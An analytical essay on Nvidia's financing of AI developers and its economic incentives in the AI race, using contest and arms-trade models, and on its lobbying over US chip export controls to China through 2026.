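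Some of Nvidia's financing probably helps smaller developers most. Lenders to a new data centre typically want one large customer to promise to rent it for years, which leaves little room for start-ups. Under a model that Nvidia introduced in 2026, a neocloud buys Nvidia's hardware and Nvidia promises to pay for part of the capacity, usually for six years. The neocloud can borrow against that promise and rent the capacity to many smaller customers instead. Nvidia's obligation shrinks as those customers rent the capacity, and Nvidia receives a share of the rent above a minimum, in addition to what it earned from selling the hardware.

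The strategy might change under new leadership. NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Kress took over as interim chief executive, and Kisner expects her to continue the investments with "a little more conservatism".

### Nvidia's own models

Nvidia releases its models, including the Nemotron family, for others to download and adapt. It spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the first half of fiscal 2027, 62 percent more than a year earlier, and its spending on computing infrastructure for research more than doubled. These figures also cover chips and software, so they show only the most Nvidia could have spent on Nemotron.

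Nemotron does not appear to rival the best closed models, which developers offer only as a service. On the August call, Kress named Nemotron among the leading open models, alongside Mistral, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, and listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Grok, Meta and Gemini as the leading closed ones. Huang said that companies should rent strong intelligence wherever they can. He added that Nvidia does so and that he encourages his employees to use it as much as possible. Nvidia would have much less reason to pay for those services if Nemotron could do everything they do.

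A free model puts pressure on the prices other developers charge for access to their models, and it gives start-ups something to build on. Nvidia can also use chip deals to spread its models. When Nvidia announced in August that Amazon would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs, it also said that Amazon's cloud would offer its Nemotron models to customers.

An analyst on the call asked whether open models would hurt Nvidia by taking business from the closed developers that buy many of its chips. Huang answered that the world needs both open and closed models, and that nearly all open models run on Nvidia's hardware. In its quarterly filing, Nvidia warns that demand for its products could fall if people mainly run open models on competitors' platforms. Nemotron can therefore pay for itself through chip sales, even if the model itself earns nothing. This is a better explanation than an attempt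 to displace OpenAI, because a company trying to profit by taking a rival's customers would be unlikely to give its model away.

### When withholding chips would pay

A supplier that develops models could also favour itself by withholding chips from other developers. Economists call this vertical foreclosure. *Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on work by Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, describes it as using control of an essential input to deny that input to downstream rivals. A supplier can also deliver late, charge more or provide less technical help instead of refusing outright.

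Let *M* be the supplier's profit on the chips it would have sold to the rival, and *r* the fraction of this profit it cannot recover by selling the chips to someone else. Let *L* be the future profit it loses because other customers, fearing the same treatment, switch suppliers. The rival loses *D* in profit from its models, and the supplier's own models capture a share *d* of this. Foreclosure pays if *dD* > *rM* + *L*.

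As an invented example, suppose the rival would have bought $20 billion of chips at a margin of 75 percent, so that *M* is $15 billion. Without the chips, the rival loses $10 billion in profit from its models, and a tenth of that passes to the supplier. If chips are plentiful and the supplier can't resell any of them, it gives up $15 billion to gain $1 billion. If there is a shortage, the supplier can sell every chip to someone else at the same price, so *r* falls to zero and only the fear of losing other customers deters it from withholding the chips.

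That fear should matter a lot to Nvidia. Its recent sales amount to more than $400 billion a year. Losing 1 percent of $400 billion at the same margin would cost $3 billion in profit, three times the gain in the example. Its largest customers can already turn to Google, Amazon or AMD for some of their needs. Nemotron would also have to compete with many other models for the rival's users, so Nvidia might capture much less than a tenth.

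Nvidia could instead withhold chips from one developer to help another in which it owns shares, but it would gain even less. If it owned 5 percent of a developer that made an extra $3 billion in profit from a rival's difficulties, its part would be $150 million. It also owns shares in several competing developers, so it could lose on one holding what it gained on another.

A more plausible strategy for Nvidia is to favour certain customers to keep rival chip makers out. The American officials' questions about exclusive buyers and the condition on the Ohio campus both point to this strategy. A chip maker that cannot reach enough large customers may never sell enough to cover its design costs. Nvidia could use this strategy without any view on which AI developer should win.

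Such a strategy would also make it cheaper to withhold chips from developers later, because customers would have fewer suppliers to turn to and *L* would be smaller. Nvidia's deal for Groq's team and technology has a similar effect. SOMO reports that Nvidia did not buy the company but recorded the deal at about $17 billion, roughly two and a half times Groq's last valuation. Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still offer its technology to others, but without its founder.

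### Whether a supplier has changed who leads

CoreWeave comes closest to being an example of a supplier making a company successful. Nvidia told investors that it had helped CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale to "build entire infrastructure businesses". However, these are cloud companies. Their growth gives AI developers more places to rent compute, but it doesn't show which developer gained most.

OpenAI was already well known for ChatGPT before Nvidia's largest investments. Google trains its models mainly on its own TPUs, so Nvidia has little direct power over Google's progress. Anthropic became a leading developer while relying mainly on Amazon's and Google's chips, before Nvidia promised it any money.

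If any supplier has changed which developer leads, it is more likely to be Amazon or Google than Nvidia. Both invested in Anthropic and supplied it with accelerators while it was catching up with OpenAI, and Google did so even though Anthropic's models compete with its own. But Anthropic might have been able to raise the money elsewhere and buy Nvidia's chips, and its progress also depended on its researchers and their decisions. Its rise shows that a developer can become a leader without Nvidia's favour, but doesn't establish that support from Amazon or Google was the cause.

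In Nvidia's announcement of its August results, Huang said that a year earlier one lab had been driving the expansion of data centres, and he welcomed the fact that several labs were now growing in parallel. Nvidia's money probably contributed to that change, but the labs also had fast-growing revenue and many other investors.

The Ohio campus will be a better test because it is large and Nvidia's support goes to one named developer, OpenAI. If OpenAI pulls ahead after the data centres open, an analyst would still need to know whether OpenAI could have financed a similar site without Nvidia's guarantee, and how much later that site would have opened.

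## Does a supplier gain from a closer AI race?

A chip supplier that cares only about revenue would usually rather sell to several evenly matched AI developers than to one with a long lead. Someone trying to prevent a disaster would often prefer that one developer have a long lead. How much this conflict matters depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from racing.

### How the price of compute affects safety

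Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which developers buy their compute. Each developer pays *r* per unit and splits the compute between performance (*x*) and safety (*y*). Its performance is *p* = *Bx*ᵝ and its safety is *s* = *Ay*ᵅ/*p*ᶿ.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly results grow with compute. For example, if β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. θ is the strength of the tradeoff between safety and performance. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves *s* unless the developer puts more compute into safety. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier. That might be true of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that often crashed.

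A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets 1 and the losers get nothing, but if there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses *d*. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are *s* to 1, so *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance. In the main version of the model, losers can cause disasters too, so two developers with *s* = 9 have an 81 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

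These equations have no simple closed-form solution, so Jensen and colleagues solved them numerically, adjusting each developer's purchases in response to the others' until no developer wanted to change. They repeated this for many values of α, β, θ and the other parameters. Their results are patterns that held for all the values they tried, but they have not been proved to hold in general.

When identical developers all pay the same price, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, because doubling the compute for both uses multiplies *s* by 2 to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and the split between the two uses stays fixed, although developers in the model can change it. If θ is 2, doubling cuts *s* from 9 to about 6.4, and the risk of disaster with two developers rises from 19 to 25 percent. If θ is 0.5, *s* rises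 to 10.7 and the risk falls to 16 percent. Cheap chips therefore raise the risk when the effect of added performance outweighs the effect of added safety, and lower it otherwise. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does, so it is hard to know which case applies.

The model can also give each developer a different price for compute. If one developer's compute becomes cheap enough while its competitor still pays full price, the risk of disaster falls towards zero, provided the developers lose something in a disaster. The competitor can barely stay in the race, so the favoured developer has no need to hurry and can use its cheap compute for safety. But unless θ is low, a small discount for one developer makes disaster more likely. The result for large discounts also assumes that the prize has a fixed size.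 A developer that valued more advanced AI for its own sake might keep pushing performance even after its competitor had fallen far behind.

It is hard to tell which developer is safer to favour with a moderate discount. When one developer is more productive, helping it is safer if θ is fairly high, because a longer lead reduces the pressure on it. If θ is very high, giving no discount is safest. When one developer fears a disaster more than the other, helping the less fearful one is often safer, because the more careful developer will cut fewer corners to catch up if it falls behind.

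In this model, whoever sets the price wants safety. Jensen and colleagues mostly have governments in mind, although they note that any producer with market power over an important input could influence how safely developers behave. Nvidia has that power to some degree, but it may set prices to earn revenue rather than to promote safety.

### A supplier that wants revenue

A simple way to examine that case is a Tullock contest, in which each competitor's chance of winning is proportional to its effort, here its spending on chips. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) traces this kind of model to Gordon Tullock's work from 1967 onwards, which economists used to study rent-seeking, the competition for favours such as a government licence. The illustration below uses invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to the chip market.

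Suppose *n* equal developers compete for a prize worth 100. A developer that spends *x* out of a total of *T* wins with probability *x*/*T*, so its expected profit is 100*x*/*T* − *x*. It spends until one more unit raises its expected prize by one unit, which happens when 100(*T* − *x*)/*T*² = 1. Since each developer spends *T*/*n*, total spending is 100(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 50 with two developers and 75 with four.

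Total spending falls when one developer has less to gain. If one values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, they spend 100 × 50/150 = 33.3 between them, and the developer that values it more spends two thirds of that. If the supplier has 10 units of chips to sell, the price per unit is 5 with two equal developers, 7.5 with four, and about 3.3 with the unequal pair.

A developer can also lead because it gets more out of each chip. If both developers value the prize at 100 but one gets twice as much from each chip, total spending is 44.4, only 11 percent less than in an even race. If it gets ten times as much, spending falls to 16.5. The supplier therefore loses a lot of revenue only when the lead is very large.

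The supplier gains at the developers' expense, as each developer expects a profit of 25 when two compete but only 6.25 when four do. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), which studies organisers who design contests to get the most effort out of contestants, similarly finds that contestants gain less as their number grows. A chip supplier is even better off than such an organiser, because it receives the effort as cash and somebody else provides the prize.

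This supplier gains from having more rival developers and from a closer race between them, whereas the surest way to achieve safety in Jensen and colleagues' model is to give one developer an overwhelming lead. The supplier's interests and safety do not always conflict, however. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, a moderate discount improves safety more if it goes to the less productive developer, which is also the one a supplier would help if it wanted a closer race.

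The contest also makes it easier to add a supplier to a race model. The analyst must decide what each outcome is worth to the supplier, and here those values follow from the size of the prize and the number of developers, so the analyst doesn't have to guess them separately.

### A stake in one developer

Owning part of a developer gives the supplier a reason to want that developer to win. Suppose the supplier owns a fraction *e* of one of two equal developers. It receives 50 from chip sales and a share of that developer's expected profit of 25, or 50 + 25*e* in total. If the rival disappeared, the remaining developer would win the whole prize without having to outspend anyone, and the supplier would receive 100*e*. The supplier would be better off without the rival only if *e* is greater than two thirds.

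Nvidia's stakes in AI developers are much smaller than that, even after additions such as its part in the xAI funding round that Cen and colleagues record for January 2026. It also owns shares in several competing developers. A supplier with the same stake in both developers would get 50 + 50*e* from the race, which is more than 100*e* unless it owns them completely. By this calculation, Nvidia's investments do little to weaken its interest in having many customers.

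### Other demand, tight budgets and rival sellers

The contest model leaves out buyers that aren't racing. Banks and hospitals need chips to run models, but Anthropic catching up with OpenAI doesn't make them buy more. If these buyers spend 200, going from two racing developers to four raises the supplier's revenue from 250 to 275. That is a 10 percent increase, compared with 50 percent if only the developers bought chips.

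Growth in chip sales suggests that this other demand, or the size of the prize, matters more than the number of competitors. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. In the contest, that increase would raise total spending from 88.9 to 97.9, again by about 10 percent, and many of the newcomers are probably too small to count as equal rivals. But Nvidia's revenue in its latest reported quarter was about double its revenue a year earlier.

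Developers may also be unable to spend as much as they would choose to in the contest. If investors give each developer no more than 15, two equal developers spend 30 in total. Two that value the prize at 100 and 50 spend 27.4, so the supplier gains only 2.6 from a closer race, compared with 16.7 when budgets were unlimited. But additional developers become more valuable to the supplier, because each brings its own investors' money. Four equal developers spend 60, twice as much as two.

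A supplier can loosen these limits through circular financing, for example when a cloud company invests in a developer that rents its compute. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the rising cost of training then helps justify a higher valuation in the next funding round. If so, spending on compute helps a developer raise money for more compute, at least while investors stay confident.

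The least realistic feature of the contest is that a developer without a rival wins by buying almost nothing, when it would still have to build the AI. One way to include this is to treat the difficulty of the problem as an extra opponent that has already spent 25. A lone developer then spends 25 and succeeds half the time, while two developers spend 43.3 in total and four spend 57.6. The supplier still prefers more developers, but it now makes reasonable sales to a lone one.

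The same change removes any reason for a supplier to want a rival to its developer gone. A supplier that owned a developer outright would get 53.3 in total from a race between two developers and 50 if its own developer worked alone. The two-thirds threshold existed only because a lone developer was certain to win, at no cost.

Competing chip sellers divide the revenue. A firm that sells 86 percent of accelerators, the share that *Artificial Intelligence* gives for Nvidia, gets 43 of the 50 that two developers spend and 64.5 of the 75 that four spend, so it still gains from a more crowded race. Competition also lowers prices, and the effect on spending depends on how chips affect the chances of winning. *Military Procurement, Industry Structure and Regional Conflict*, a study of military spending by Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues, shows that if the ratio of the two sides' strengths decides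 who wins, the price of weapons has no effect on how much each side spends. The same is true in the Tullock contest. If the price of chips halves, developers buy twice as many for the same money, and their chances of winning don't change.

The extra chips may leave developers no better off and everyone else worse off. *Consumption Externalities and Product Quality* (Banerjee and Hirao, 1995) found that fiercer competition between arms producers leads two rival countries to arm more heavily, with no effect on either country's welfare if their demand is symmetric. For AI, Jensen and colleagues' first result is that cheaper compute raises the risk of disaster whenever θ is greater than α/β. In that case, a monopolist that kept prices high would unintentionally keep the risk lower.

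But in the Tullock contest, developers spend 50 whether the supplier sells ten units or one, so a monopolist should make as few chips as it can. Nvidia instead tries hard to secure more supply. Dunne and colleagues find that spending falls as prices rise when the winner depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths, and they suspect that real conflicts mix this form of contest with the Tullock form. Demand from outside the race would also respond to price. Nvidia's efforts to expand suggest that at least one of these things is true of chips, so the contest's exact figures are less reliable than their direction.

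### Old chips against new ones

Chips last for years, so Nvidia's new chips compete with those it has already sold. The economist Ronald Coase described this durable-goods problem in 1972. A monopolist that first sells at a high price to the buyers willing to pay most will later want to cut the price to reach everyone else. Those first buyers can anticipate the cut and may wait for it.

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) applies the idea to Nvidia. Suppose a developer values a chip at $40,000 and expects the price to fall to $20,000 next year. Let δ measure the developer's patience, so that a benefit of $1 next year is worth δ dollars to it now. Waiting would save it $20,000, which is worth δ × $20,000 now, so Nvidia can charge at most $40,000 minus that amount today. A patient developer with δ = 0.9 will pay up to $22,000, while an impatient one with δ = 0.5 will pay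 up to $30,000.

A developer in a close race is likely to be impatient, since a year's delay could lose it the lead. This gives the supplier a second reason to welcome a close race, besides the number of chips developers want. Litowitz and colleagues similarly think Nvidia has kept gross margins near 75 percent because buyers cannot risk waiting while capacity is short, and expect margins to shrink as supply catches up and the second-hand market grows.

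Old chips also reduce what developers need to buy. If each of the two developers in the contest already owns chips that would cost 10 to replace, together they spend 30 on new chips instead of 50. The supplier can recover most of the loss by making its old chips obsolete. If a new generation offers five times the performance for the same money, each developer's old chips could be matched for only 2, and combined spending rises back to 46. Litowitz and colleagues list a new Nvidia generation every two years from 2022 to 2028, each with roughly five times the inference throughput of the last.

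People disagree about how long a chip stays useful. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), puts it at one to three years and criticises companies for spreading the cost over five or six. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that older chips find buyers who use them for inference and other work, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). That may reassure the chips' owners, but it also implies that old chips take some sales from new ones.

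Electricity limits this effect. Jensen Huang has argued that customers would lose money by using competitors' chips even if they were free, because a data centre has only so much power and Nvidia's chips produce more with it. Litowitz and colleagues counter that customers already own Nvidia's older chips, so those are also free to use. But if power is the constraint, an old chip uses electricity that a new one could use more productively, so Huang's argument supports replacing the old chip. The durable-goods problem should therefore affect Nvidia most where power is plentiful.

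### Models in which the seller makes choices

Models of the AI race leave out the chip seller, but economists have modelled arms sellers for decades. The comparison is reasonable because a purchase by one side makes the other feel less secure. In *Trading Arms*, Malizard and Pietri describe this insecurity as the main source of demand in traditional models of the arms trade.

Vesperoni (2014), in *War profiteering*, asks when an arms dealer that wants only profit will sell to both sides of a conflict. The dealer makes each side a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It profits most by selling to both if the two sides' shares always add up to the whole prize and weapons are cheap enough to supply.

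For example, two unarmed rivals would each get 50 of a prize of 100, and weapons would raise one side's share to 75 if the other had none. The dealer could sell to one side for 25. If it offers weapons to both, each side gets 50 with weapons or 25 without, so each pays 25. The dealer earns 50, and the rivals split the prize as they would have unarmed.

The answer can change if fighting damages the prize. In one version of the model, the prize shrinks as the two sides arm, and the dealer does best by selling to only one of them. An AI race that makes disaster more likely is similar, if the developers consider the danger when deciding what to pay. If they ignore it, the supplier still does best by selling to everyone.

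Vesperoni supports the theory with historical examples. The gunmakers of Liège supplied both the Dutch rebels and Spain, and in the nineteenth century Krupp, Armstrong and Remington all sold to both Russia and the Ottoman Empire. He chose cases in which opponents shared a supplier, so the examples show that this happens but not how often. During the Cold War, when governments controlled most of the arms trade, they sold almost entirely to their allies.

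A seller can even profit from not selling. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts from the case of Ukraine, which received US aid and Russian debt relief as it gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In an invented example, two buyers each value a weapon at 10 but would lose 30 if the other got it. The seller can charge one of them 40, which is the weapon's value plus the harm avoided. Or it can charge each buyer 30 for a promise to sell to neither, which brings in 60.

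In principle, a leading developer could pay a chip supplier in the same way to leave its rivals short of chips. This would be much harder to arrange than in the model, where the seller has one indivisible object and everyone believes its threats. Nvidia sells millions of chips, a rival could turn to Google or AMD, and competition authorities would probably object to the payment.

*The Economics of the International Arms Trade* (Levine, Sen and Smith, 1993) models competing governments that weigh income from arms sales against the effect of buyers' behaviour on their own security. In the model, a buyer's behaviour depends on its stock of arms and, if it looks ahead, on whether it believes a supplier's threat of an embargo or promise of new deliveries. Chips accumulate in much the same way, so a developer with full data centres has less to fear from a threat to stop selling.

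*The arms trade and arms control* (Levine and Smith, 1995) uses a related model to assess a cartel of suppliers that would tax arms exports and give the proceeds to the buyers. A similar tax on accelerators would raise the price of compute for everyone. By Jensen and colleagues' first result, this helps only if θ is greater than α/β. The tax might also encourage large customers to make their own chips. *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation* (Levine and Smith, 2000) warns that restricting arms exports can give buyers more reason to produce their own.

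Recent models of AI supply chains let an upstream seller make its own choices, but the seller is a company that provides AI models. In *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), this company supplies a model to application developers and competes with them through its own application. It has less incentive to hold them back if they can easily switch to another provider. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), a provider sells computing services to two competing firms, which use them to adapt the provider's model for customers such as lawyers.

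Qian and colleagues' results suggest that the provider's profit depends on how the two firms compete. Policies that make the firms compete harder on quality always raise the provider's profit and lower the firms' own, but policies that increase price competition can reduce the provider's profit, because a firm that earns less from each customer has less reason to pay for a better model. If the same holds for chips, Nvidia should welcome a race to build the most capable model and worry about a price war between developers.

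### What the supplier could lose

A disaster could also hurt the supplier, by damaging its business or prompting a ban on large training runs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates Armstrong and colleagues' race model in a form that helps show how large that loss would have to be to outweigh any gain from a closer race. When the teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk of disaster on one setting of the model is 67 percent with two teams and 80 percent with four.

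Going from two developers to four raises the supplier's revenue in the contest by 25 and, on these figures, adds about 13 percentage points of risk. The supplier would therefore prefer two developers only if a disaster cost it more than about 188, almost twice the value of the prize. Combining two simple models is crude, and the risk figures are extreme, but a smaller increase in risk would raise this threshold. If two more developers added only 1 percentage point, the threshold would be 2,500. A company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

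The supplier can also lose from some attempts to make the race safer. Bova and colleagues study a Windfall Clause, a pledge by developers to donate much of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. They find that developers would often benefit from joining, because a smaller prize for the winner gives every developer less reason to cut corners on safety. A smaller prize also gives them less reason to buy chips. If two developers in the contest pledged half the prize, their spending would fall from 50 to 25. Developers can make the pledge without the supplier's agreement, but a supplier that expected the pledge could offer them better terms for staying out.

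## Has Nvidia changed government policy on chip exports?

Nvidia has probably won better terms for selling chips to China than the US government would otherwise have offered, most clearly in 2025. But it failed to prevent several sets of controls, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to taking some of these decisions away from President Trump. It is harder to say how much Nvidia changed policy, because trade talks with China and the beliefs of Trump's own officials also encouraged looser controls.

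### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

BIS, the export-control bureau, introduced its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. A chip needed a licence only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by lowering only one of these speeds. It made the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the originals but exchange data more slowly (400 gigabytes a second for the A800, compared with 600 for the A100). According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

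In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-exchange test and began judging chips by total processing performance and performance density, which is roughly performance per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 failed the new test. A month later, Nvidia announced three more chips for China, of which the H20 mattered most. The H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores. Its total processing performance is about 2,400, compared with about 15,800 for the H100 and a main threshold of 4,800. But Nvidia gave it fast memory, which greatly helps with inference.

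When the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, its order also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or data exchange speed. Nvidia then said it would develop other chips for China, using cheaper memory instead of the high-bandwidth memory that BIS had restricted in December 2024.

In one sense, Nvidia has shaped the rules since the beginning, because the government wrote each new version partly in response to the last chip the company had designed. Nvidia would not have wanted this kind of influence. The redesigns gave it about a year of sales with the A800 and about 17 months with the H20, and each time the government tightened the controls. AMD also tuned chips to fall just under the thresholds, and a Chinese memory maker reportedly recalculated its chips' features to do the same, so an analyst could have predicted the redesigns without knowing anything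 specific to Nvidia.

### The diffusion rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partner countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, while China, Russia and North Korea could expect a refusal. Most other countries faced limits on the total computing power they could each import, although data centres that BIS had approved in advance could get chips more easily. Nvidia, which had previously worried mainly about restrictions on sales to China, now faced restrictions in most of its foreign markets.

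Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, immediately published a statement that called the rule misguided and praised the approach of the first Trump administration. Trump was about to return to office. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

Nvidia got what it had asked for, but the administration might well have dropped its predecessor's last-minute rule even if the company had stayed silent. Oracle and Microsoft had also criticised the rule, and the European Commission had objected to its treatment of some member states. BIS said that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Trump was also visiting the Gulf that week to promote chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of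 which were in the rule's middle group.

Part of the victory was also temporary. The withdrawn diffusion rule would have restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres in third countries, and BIS's November 2026 rule has since restricted that access.

### Fifteen percent of the H20

The H20 order led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy* (Saari, 2025) describes an "arduous lobbying campaign" over the following months, including a meeting between Huang and Trump in early July. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. The government granted them in August, on the condition that Nvidia hand over 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. Trump said at the time that he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent and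 that Huang had persuaded him to accept less.

The arrangement's legal basis is uncertain. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a separate law bars BIS from charging for export licences. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips".

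A share of revenue also gives the government a financial reason to keep allowing exports, which suits Nvidia whether or not anyone planned it. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H20s, the Treasury would receive $1.5 billion, which it would lose if officials later decided that the chips were too dangerous to export.

Nvidia earned much less from the deal than it had hoped. S&P Global reported in July 2025 that Nvidia had told Chinese customers its stock of the chip was limited and that TSMC had no spare capacity to quickly make more. In September, the Chinese authorities told companies to stop buying it.

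### A quarter of the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, which is between six and seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the threshold BIS set in 2023. Trump excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips from the deal.

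BIS set out the conditions in January 2026. Nvidia had to protect supply to American customers and limit its H200 shipments to China to half the volume it sold in the United States. An independent laboratory had to test the chips before export, and buyers had to show that they had adequate security and would not use the chips for military purposes.

Huang later told House lawmakers that Trump had asked for 50 percent of Nvidia's China chip sales, according to the transcript of a 1 December 2026 interview cited in Cameron (2026), *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Huang offered 15 percent and they agreed on 25, much closer to his figure than to Trump's. On $10 billion of sales, Nvidia would pay $2.5 billion less at 25 percent than at 50.

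This account of the bargaining is the most direct evidence that a supplier has changed the terms of export policy, though it comes from Huang himself. It fits Trump's account of the H20 negotiation. The bargaining shows that Nvidia affected what it paid for the licence, but it is weaker evidence of why Trump was willing to grant one. A president who opens with a price has probably already accepted the sale in principle, and Huang told lawmakers that Trump saw it as an "opportunity for the United States".

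Nvidia has not gained much from the H200 either. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the company has stopped selling the chip under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter, about 2 percent of its total revenue.

### The defence bills of 2025 and 2026

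Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In 2025 senators attached the GAIN AI Act to their version. The act would have required exporters to make several certifications before selling advanced chips to China or another country under an American arms embargo. They would have had to certify that American buyers had been given the first chance to buy the chips, and that the sale would not create a backlog in the United States. They would also have had to certify that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms than American buyers, and would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyer's own country.

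Supporters of the proposed export limits, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025), called them a measured way to "serve American buyers first". Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the limits, while Nvidia and the White House lobbied against them. In early December negotiators left them out of the final bill, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described as a massive win for the company. Trump announced the H200 decision five days later. Senators also proposed the SAFE Act, which, according to the investor site Parameter, would have made the Commerce Department spend 30 months refusing licences for any chip more powerful than those it already permitted.

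Legislators revived the proposals in stronger form in July 2026, when they added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions. White House officials gave congressional staff their comments in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

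The bill's prospects then improved because of allegations involving Huang. In November, news broke that American officials suspected a woman with whom he had had an affair worked for Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned but returned 11 days later. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), a Reuters report, listed three chip measures that might be included in the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time on 3 December. Faisal says Scott's was the last approval the measures needed before congressional leaders could put them in the package.

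| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
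| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing in China of chip-making machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allied governments to align their own controls |

On 6 December 2026, Congress still had to pass the package and Trump still had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), thinks Trump will have to sign almost anything in a bill that provides the defence spending he wants. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

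The ban on Blackwell chips would cost Nvidia little at first, since the administration has not been letting it sell them to China. If the ban took effect this month and lasted the minimum 18 months, it would end in mid-2028, when Blackwell will be about four years old and the government might be willing to license it anyway. More importantly, the AI OVERWATCH Act would reduce the president's control over licences. Nvidia got its licences for the H20 and H200 by dealing with a president who could grant them alone. Under the Act, he could not license Blackwell during the ban, and Congress could block a licence for the H200.

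### Lobbyists, a trade association and the president

Nvidia built its lobbying operation quickly. *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026) reports that the company spent nearly $5 million on lobbying in 2025 and had 34 lobbyists, up from 4 in 2022. *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (Zafar) puts its spending in one quarter of 2025 at close to $1 million. According to Legis1, which tracks Congress, Nvidia added ten outside lobbyists in a single registration, including a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader and a former deputy chief of staff to the Republican majority leader. Nvidia's own staff worked on the defence bill and the Chip Security Act.

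The company also worked through the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip firms. In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime member of the association's board, had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve sales to China. Sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day to officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department issues export licences.

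Turner reports that the association itself spent $1.8 million in 2025, the most in its history. Adding Nvidia's spending brings the total to under $7 million, so the $10.5 million must cover a longer period or include other spending. A former association official said Teter had co-opted the association. That may be right, but other members also had chips to sell to China, and AMD received the same terms for its MI308 as Nvidia did. Teter's involvement alone is unsurprising, since Nvidia's policy requires the general counsel to approve any lobbying on the company's behalf.

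These sums are tiny for Nvidia, which takes in $5 million of revenue about every six minutes. MarketBeat's *How Nvidia's chips became central to the U.S.-China trade war* puts its potential sales of AI chips in China at $50 billion. At a gross margin of 75 percent, those sales would yield $37.5 billion in gross profit. A $5 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of winning those sales by about one in 7,500. A company with this much at stake should lobby even if it expects to fail, so the size of the campaign is poor evidence that it worked.

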